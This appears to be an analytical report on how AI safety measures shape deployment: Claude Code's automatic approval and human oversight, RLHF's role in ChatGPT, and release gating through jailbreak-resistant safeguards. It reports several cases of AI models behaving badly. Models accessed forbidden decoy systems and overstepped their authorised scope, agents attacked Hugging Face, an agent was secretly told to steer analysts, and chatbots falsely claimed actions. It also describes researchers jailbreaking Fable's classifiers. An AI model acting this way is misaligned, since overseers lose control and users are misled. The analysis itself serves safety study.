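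Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working to the moment it stops.) Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they shift from checking each action in advance to letting Claude run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user spotted a mistake. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

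Growing trust is only one explanation for the rise in automatic approval. People who found Claude unreliable had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some beginners may also have wanted automatic approval but not yet found the setting.

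The user's skill matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that each prompt from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts may simply give instructions that an agent can follow for longer. But part of this link comes from how expertise was measured, because Claude rated it from the transcripts and counted precise instructions towards a high rating.

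The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

### Unused autonomy

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest runs grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only reason and that users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per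 session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong. Users switch to new models at different times and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, both of which would smooth out a jump. One would expect the same staff figures if the models had simply improved. Anthropic also points out that METR credited Claude Opus 4.5 with tasks of nearly five hours, whereas the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. But it concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since a time horizon measures a task's difficulty and not how long an agent runs.

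The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies would earn more if customers agreed.

If the overhang is real, making models more reliable might not lengthen unsupervised work much in the short run, because users already supervise models more closely than the models' reliability requires. Anything that persuades users to stop approving each action would lengthen it more.

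There is a strong commercial reason to look for ways to let agents work longer unsupervised. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for people. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (Business Today) reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

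### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic responded by having an automatic check approve or block actions in the user's place. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the check as a preview in March, and all users could turn it on from July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though people who had already chosen another setting could keep it. In October, Anthropic said it would soon make the check the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

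Anthropic also loosened its advice. In March, it still recommended using the automatic check only in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. By August, it recommended that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Anthropic first supports the change by noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more convincing. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared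 early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. For this kind of danger, keeping human approvals alongside the check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. People can also be attentive when a decision seems to matter; users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. And Anthropic, which commissioned the study, sells the product. But the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check only 116, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the check to let through more than the testers did.

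Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two settings and the figures don't show how often each kind of session was flagged.

Adopters on the business plans shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. But they had chosen to turn the feature on, and the programmers with the most to gain from it were those with a lot of well-defined work, who might have shipped more changes anyway. To measure the feature's effect, Anthropic would have to turn it on for a random selection of users, and counting their changes still wouldn't measure the value of those changes.

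Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase must come from Claude no longer asking for permission. Her customer stories are more useful for understanding why auto mode leads to longer unsupervised work, though Anthropic naturally chose them to show its product in a good light. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. Now that auto mode can check actions automatically, Kai Zhou, an engineer there, runs three or four sessions at a time and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He still approves actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

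Nuro's experience closely matches the second link in the causal chain, because the firm gave its agents more autonomy once a safety measure removed its objection. Other users had been less cautious from the start. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely. Switching to the automatic check would protect those users better without giving Claude any more freedom.

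The check is still the clearest case of one measure that reduces a risk and probably raises output. It is useful to firms like Nuro because it lets their engineers stop watching, so a funder who wanted only to reduce the risk would struggle to get that effect alone.

### Why people miss rare errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they would need to step in, which leaves them least prepared when their intervention matters most.

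A related problem is automation complacency, in which people expect a machine to work without knowing whether it will. According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), more automation usually improves routine performance but makes people much worse at noticing failures and reacting to them. Research cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that people detect a signal less often as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers fits the effect of longer watching. The experiment didn't test the effect of rarity, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command.

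Dangerous commands are easier to recognise than subtle mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. In another third, the tests failed visibly, and in the rest the code was correct.

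Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants fixed only 28. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

Frequent users of agents were no better at fixing silent defects than infrequent users. Skill in Python, the language used in the tasks, did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. These results complicate Anthropic's reassuring account of experienced users. Hundreds of sessions with an agent may make people more willing to let it work unsupervised without making them better at judging its work.

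Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this is right, a single success was enough to make people less careful, and a more reliable agent would produce long runs of successes. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call it suggestive. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Telling reviewers what they missed might help, though practice could explain some of the gain.

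Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so errors were common. Supervisors of a good agent would see far fewer errors and might do worse, although they might also be more careful with code they had to keep using.

People who approve an agent's larger decisions may be providing less of an independent check than they think. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They weren't missing mistakes, since both options were reasonable. But 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation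 reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

### When better agents get less checking

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 jobs and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. Developers then cut the errors to 10. The reviewer now sees errors so rarely that they lose concentration and catch only 20%, so 8 still get through.

| | Errors per 1,000 jobs | Share caught | Errors that get through |
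|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent with review | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Improved agent with review | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Improved agent without review | 10 | None | 10 |

The agent is ten times better, but the number of errors that get through falls by only a fifth. If the firm then gives the agent 25% more work, as many errors get through as before.

The firm would also have good reason to stop reviewing. At the $20 per review assumed in the earlier cost model, the cost of catching one error rises from about $222 to $10,000. Without review, ten errors get through, the same number as before the agent improved. The research would then have made the work cheaper without reducing mistakes.

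How realistic this is depends on how steeply the catch rate falls, and none of these experiments measured that rate at two different error rates. If the reviewer still caught 60% after the improvement, only four errors would get through instead of ten. A firm could measure its own catch rate by planting errors in its agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

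Automatic checks could preserve more of the gain because they don't get tired. If a check caught 89% of errors both before and after the improvement, the number that get through would fall from 11 to about one. But Anthropic's 89% figure is for clearly dangerous commands, and silent defects like those in the programming experiment may be much harder to catch.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument favors Anthropic's business, which sells autonomous agents, but its testers' poor results support it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to improve human oversight instead, for example by adding deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating reviewers and giving people practice at the work they supervise. Most of these measures would use up some of the time that automatic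 approval saves, so firms that adopted agents to save time may be reluctant to introduce them.

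## Human feedback training and the launch of ChatGPT

Critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) say it created ChatGPT and so set off the commercial race in AI. Alignment researchers developed the method, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became famous within weeks. Safety researchers still disagree about how much of that success is due to RLHF. It almost certainly made ChatGPT better, but there is only weak evidence that a similar product would have taken much longer without it.

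### How the method works

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets. If a user types a question, it may add more questions, because many web pages list questions. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that people had to write elaborate prompts with examples to get good answers from such models.

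In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used three steps to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. They called the result InstructGPT.

1. *Demonstrations.* A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step alone is called supervised fine-tuning.
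2. *A reward model.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model learned to give each answer a score that predicts these rankings.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

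The scores translate into probabilities. If the reward model gives answer A a score of r_A and answer B a score of r_B, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two means 88%. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the scores describe their shared taste rather roughly. In the third step, the language model therefore doesn't simply chase the highest score. It maximises

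r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the demonstration-trained model gives to it. The second term, whose strength is β, penalises answers that the earlier model would have found very unlikely. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

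Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015, and he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. That year he and others published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which used people's judgements to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Giving 5,000 judgements took people about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. The low price mattered because most researchers he talked to thought the approach was too expensive to be practical. He wanted to overcome that objection so that people would work on the harder problem of what to do when humans can't tell whether an answer is good.

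Progress on language was slower. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first project on language models in 2019, and after a follow-up project the method seemed ready for production. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and the company's alignment team published InstructGPT in March 2022.

### What InstructGPT showed

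Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short commentary written soon afterwards, predicted that the result would interest even researchers who cared only about capabilities, since it gave "equal performance" at about a hundredth of the size. "Equal performance" overstates the result, because the raters judged which answers they liked on prompts typical of OpenAI's customers, and they can prefer a small model's answers even if it knows less than a large one. A small model is still far cheaper to run, so the commercial appeal was plain months before ChatGPT.

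Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much each step contributed. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, then the model trained on demonstrations alone, and they liked the models trained with reinforcement learning most. At full size, InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and the demonstration-only model in about 73%. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the answers, but the experiment didn't measure how many more people would use a product because of that improvement.

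InstructGPT was also more dependable. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But its scores on some reading and translation tests fell, and the researchers had to mix in more ordinary pretraining to limit the losses. These results fit Christiano's view that RLHF speeds up dangerous AI mainly by making models more useful, rather than by adding directly risky capabilities.

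### Galactica and ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew it within days after people showed that it produced false and offensive text. Meta hadn't trained Galactica with RLHF. On 30 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, adapted to conversations. ChatGPT stayed online, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

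OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", which encourages readers to treat the launches of Galactica and ChatGPT as if they were an experiment without and with the method. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), a reporter who had been disappointed by Galactica's antisemitic output asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was happy to find that it seemed to have some safeguards.

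But ChatGPT failed in similar ways to Galactica on its first day. A user got it to write a non-fiction-style piece on the health benefits of eating crushed glass, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked who needed Galactica when they had ChatGPT. OpenAI had warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and presented the launch as a free research preview, whereas Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who need real references. The models also had different training data, their companies had different reputations to protect, and OpenAI ran a separate filter to block some unsafe content.

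The Galactica demonstration also ended because Meta withdrew it, not because it lacked users. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that bad output can embarrass a company into withdrawing a model. It can't show that RLHF kept ChatGPT from being withdrawn, since nobody launched Galactica with RLHF or ChatGPT without it. Nielsen's comparison with Tay has the same weakness, and Tay's underlying technology was also six years older.

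### The $10 billion charge

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway, that it wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits, and that alignment research needed it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone should count as something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he called "approximately the only difference from GPT-3".

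The product history doesn't support that last phrase. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer model that finished training in early 2022 and that Schulman's team found good at helping with code. Habryka also put the gap between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the gap was nearly two and a half years. The longer gap leaves more room for improvements unrelated to RLHF. It also helps his argument that nobody was about to seize the opportunity, because companies went longer without pursuing it.

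The $10 billion increase that Habryka claimed is small relative to total investment in AI. He guessed that the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, including what companies such as Google spend internally, which would make the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. They disagreed more about how much the money would speed up AGI. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

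Those figures describe the effect of the whole launch, and RLHF accounts for only part of it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, which would make RLHF's share almost zero. Both were guessing, but their disagreement over RLHF's share matters more than the one over billions, and there is some evidence on it.

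### Simpler training and the chat window

OpenAI sold several versions of its models to developers before it released ChatGPT to everyone.

| Product | Release | Training after pretraining | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | None | Developer interface |
| text-davinci-002 | Earlier in 2022 | Imitation of human-written answers and of top-rated model answers | Developer interface |
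| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | RLHF | Developer interface |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | RLHF, with conversations added | Free chat page |

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, unlike its predecessor. Christiano had seen direct comparisons between the two that suggested a real but modest improvement. Schulman's account also supports Christiano's view. Asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have got pretty close without reinforcement learning, though it would have taken real work. Schulman has spent his career on reinforcement learning and helped invent PPO, so he had little reason to play down the importance of reinforcement learning.

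However, the simpler methods also depend on human feedback. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that text-davinci-002 learned from both human-written answers and model answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. Schulman's alternative was to train the model over several rounds on its own answers after people had edited them. He doubted that a single round of training on purely human-written answers would have been enough. If he is right, OpenAI could have done without the reinforcement learning but not without people judging and correcting what the model produced. Nielsen's complaint would then not apply to RLHF in the narrow sense, but it would mostly still apply to practical alignment work in general.

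Habryka thought Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which became hostile to its users in February 2023, was a test of the simpler methods. Another writer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that such a product was economically unviable. Other commenters pointed out that Microsoft might just have trained it badly, and that users were planting web pages to provoke it. Microsoft also kept the chatbot running, but limited the length of conversations. The episode is weak evidence about RLHF, but it shows why average quality may be the wrong measure of a training method. One commenter suggested that RLHF helps only modestly with giving good answers and more with avoiding bad ones. If companies decide on releases by imagining the worst headline, a method that looks only slightly better in ordinary comparisons could still determine whether they release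 a product.

Another reply is that ChatGPT's chat interface mattered more than its training. For months, OpenAI had been selling models that followed instructions, but they never became as popular. ChatGPT was free, needed no programming and looked like a conversation. Christiano agreed that these differences mattered much more than RLHF. In his view, the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become until ChatGPT came out.

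The release dates make it hard to tell how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Developers had been using the instruction-following model text-davinci-002 for months, but it was trained without RLHF. Its RLHF successor had been on sale for only two days when ChatGPT overshadowed it. The older models' obscurity shows that supervised training and a developer interface weren't enough to cause a sensation, but OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. One commenter who had tried holding conversations with text-davinci-002 was unimpressed, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a chat page built around the older model would have been a worse product.

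The chat format also improved the training. Schulman told Patel that the people preparing training data were confused about what a "nice or helpful" continuation of a text should be, but had a good intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. As a result, the model behaved more sensibly and had a better sense of its own limits. Early versions claimed to have sent emails or ordered taxis, and about 30 examples were enough to fix this. It is therefore somewhat artificial to separate the effects of the interface from those of the training.

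### Whether others would have done it anyway

By the end of 2022, researchers outside OpenAI's alignment team had also trained models to follow instructions, using collections of academic exercises. Google did this with FLAN in 2021. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to their own version of FLAN 78% of the time, partly because OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, while the exercises were mostly questions with short, checkable answers.

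DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022). Sparrow counts against Habryka's claim that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had its own RLHF system. But Habryka wanted to see teams that didn't trace back to Christiano's circle, and Sparrow's team did. Irving, who had led the early language work at OpenAI, had moved to DeepMind and was a senior researcher on Sparrow. Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. Nearly everyone using RLHF on chatbots in 2022 had learned it from the same small group, so their work can't show how long researchers outside that group would have taken to invent it.

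Christiano thought Schulman was the person most likely to have developed RLHF independently. Schulman turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Neither could prove what Schulman would have done, but Schulman's own account shows that he came to the idea of a chatbot for a practical reason. While working on a system that answered questions by searching the web, he noticed that people always wanted to ask follow-up questions.

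GPT-4's release date puts a rough limit on the effect of ChatGPT's launch. Christiano thought that GPT-4 would have closed the gap between what models could do and what the public believed they could do, even if nothing before it had. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT added $10 billion a year to investment, and GPT-4 would otherwise have done the same from March, ChatGPT's launch brought forward about $3 billion of spending.

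That limit doesn't apply to RLHF, because OpenAI used it on GPT-4 as well. Schulman recalled that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 occasionally gave amazing answers but also hallucinated a lot and were sometimes "pretty unhinged", so the company didn't consider them ready. His account is some of the clearest evidence that unreliability delayed a product. Without RLHF, OpenAI might have needed longer to make either model presentable, or it might have used repeated rounds of supervised training instead.

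Christiano accepts that doing work sooner has an effect even if somebody else would soon have done it. When a critic suggested that RLHF must have been neutral if it was inevitable, he replied that timing matters in most of science and engineering, and that one has to weigh the harm of acceleration against the benefit. Inevitability would reduce the benefit as well as the harm. If others would have developed RLHF by 2022, his early work gave alignment researchers a head start rather than a method they would otherwise have lacked.

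He answered that the head start came between 2017 and 2020, when RLHF had little commercial value but alignment researchers could use it to study how training on human judgement fails and to build more ambitious methods on top of it. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a difficult question. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

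In the comments, he also said the most compelling objection was that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked on small models. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3, and he had misjudged the size of model that debate would need by a factor of about 100. This objection considerably weakens his third defence. The early work may still have trained people and settled doubts about cost, but researchers had to wait for larger models anyway to do the main research it was supposed to make possible.

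### Evidence that could settle it

An experiment could separate the effect of the training method from that of the chat interface. OpenAI would train GPT-3.5 twice, once with repeated supervised rounds and once with RLHF, spending the same amount on human labour each time. It would offer each version to randomly chosen users, half through a chat page and half through the old developer interface. It would then measure how many were still using it a month later and how often it produced something alarming. If the supervised chatbot kept nearly as many users, Christiano would be right that the reinforcement learning hardly mattered. But the experiment couldn't recreate the novelty of November 2022, and users now compare every chatbot with much better ones.

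OpenAI's records would provide more evidence about timing. Schulman's team let friends and family use the chatbot for a while before the public launch, and its logs might show how testers responded to versions with and without reinforcement learning. Internal discussions might show what rate of bad answers would have stopped the release. Google's and Anthropic's plans from the same months would help to establish when the nearest substitute would have launched. If a company had a supervised chatbot scheduled for early 2023, RLHF probably brought the boom forward by a few months at most. If every company had tested one and judged it too embarrassing to release, Habryka's estimate would look low.

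## Safety tests and safeguards as conditions of release

Some AI developers promise not to release a dangerous model until they have adequate safeguards for it. When their safety teams build those safeguards, the company can release a model it was holding back. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example, because Anthropic offers the same model with fewer safeguards only to organisations it has approved. Safety work seems to have enabled OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in the same way. Both companies decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough. Elsewhere, the link between safety work and release is weaker.

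### How the gate works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). A model is also Critical if it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

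A company can satisfy such a rule without making the model less capable if it stops ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore has commercial value. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, limit who gets access, and look for patterns of misuse afterwards. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them.

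Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin annoys many people because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

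### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that defend important software. The model could autonomously find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that redirect risky cybersecurity requests, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, went to the existing partners, who by then numbered roughly 200. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no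 existing safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Penn, its head of product management, was blunter about handing risky requests to the weaker model. "That is the core of why we have been able to release Fable," she said, according to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*

Comparing April with June can't fully confirm this, because Anthropic had also replaced the model and cut the price by more than half. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is much better, because they came out on the same day at the same price and share an underlying model, but only the one with the full safeguards was released to everyone. The partners who received the less restricted version have different needs from other customers, but Anthropic chose them because it didn't think that version was safe for general use.

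The safeguards were strong but not perfect. An external bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. To do this, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

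Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought competition partly explained the release, because being first with such a model matters. But he thought getting the model to customers at scale without being reckless was harder than building it, and told Help Net Security in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that "the hard part was never building the capability". If he is right, extra work on safeguards brought the release forward more than extra work on the model would have.

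Anthropic has kept the arrangement. Its September announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic again said that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

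### The jailbreak that took Fable off sale

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

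Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It later tested several weaker models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers examined the new safeguards, the controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

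The new classifier probably helped, but in the negotiations Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the public share sale the company was preparing. The government had also let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again before Fable returned, although Mythos has fewer safeguards. That suggests officials cared about who was using the models as well as how well they resisted jailbreaks.

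If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier made almost no difference to what an attacker could do, since other models offered the same help. It may still have helped the company return its best public model to sale worldwide. A safeguard can therefore have great commercial value even if it removes little risk. In this case, that value depended on what the government was willing to accept.

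### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

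OpenAI's tests suggest that its safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. OpenAI also tested whether the models would break into forbidden systems when a task was difficult. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests, while Astra kept to its task.

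The safeguards very probably made the release possible, since OpenAI had a written rule against deploying such a model without them and still restricts the abilities that triggered the rule. It is unclear how effective they had to be. About one prohibited request in twelve still got through in the tests, and "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify an acceptable rate. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would also have released Astra if the safeguards had blocked only 80% of prohibited requests, or how many weeks it took to gain the last few percentage points.

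In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, its second model to meet the Critical threshold, less than eight weeks after the first. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. It went to most of ChatGPT's paying users and to developers, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI gives the example of using it to copy details from invoices into accounting software. If safeguards carry over this easily, building them has a larger commercial effect than one product launch would suggest, though OpenAI still has to test them on each new model.

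OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from September 2026. It shipped a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol. When Terra came out, OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol and the older GPT-6 Astra for the most complex coding, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was still unavailable.

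This is the best evidence that a failed safety test can stop a product, though OpenAI also had to consider its reputation after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The fault was that the model overstepped while doing legitimate tasks, which classifiers that screen users' requests do little to prevent. For GPT-6.1 Astra, alignment research would therefore have the most commercial value.

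### Apple's delayed Siri

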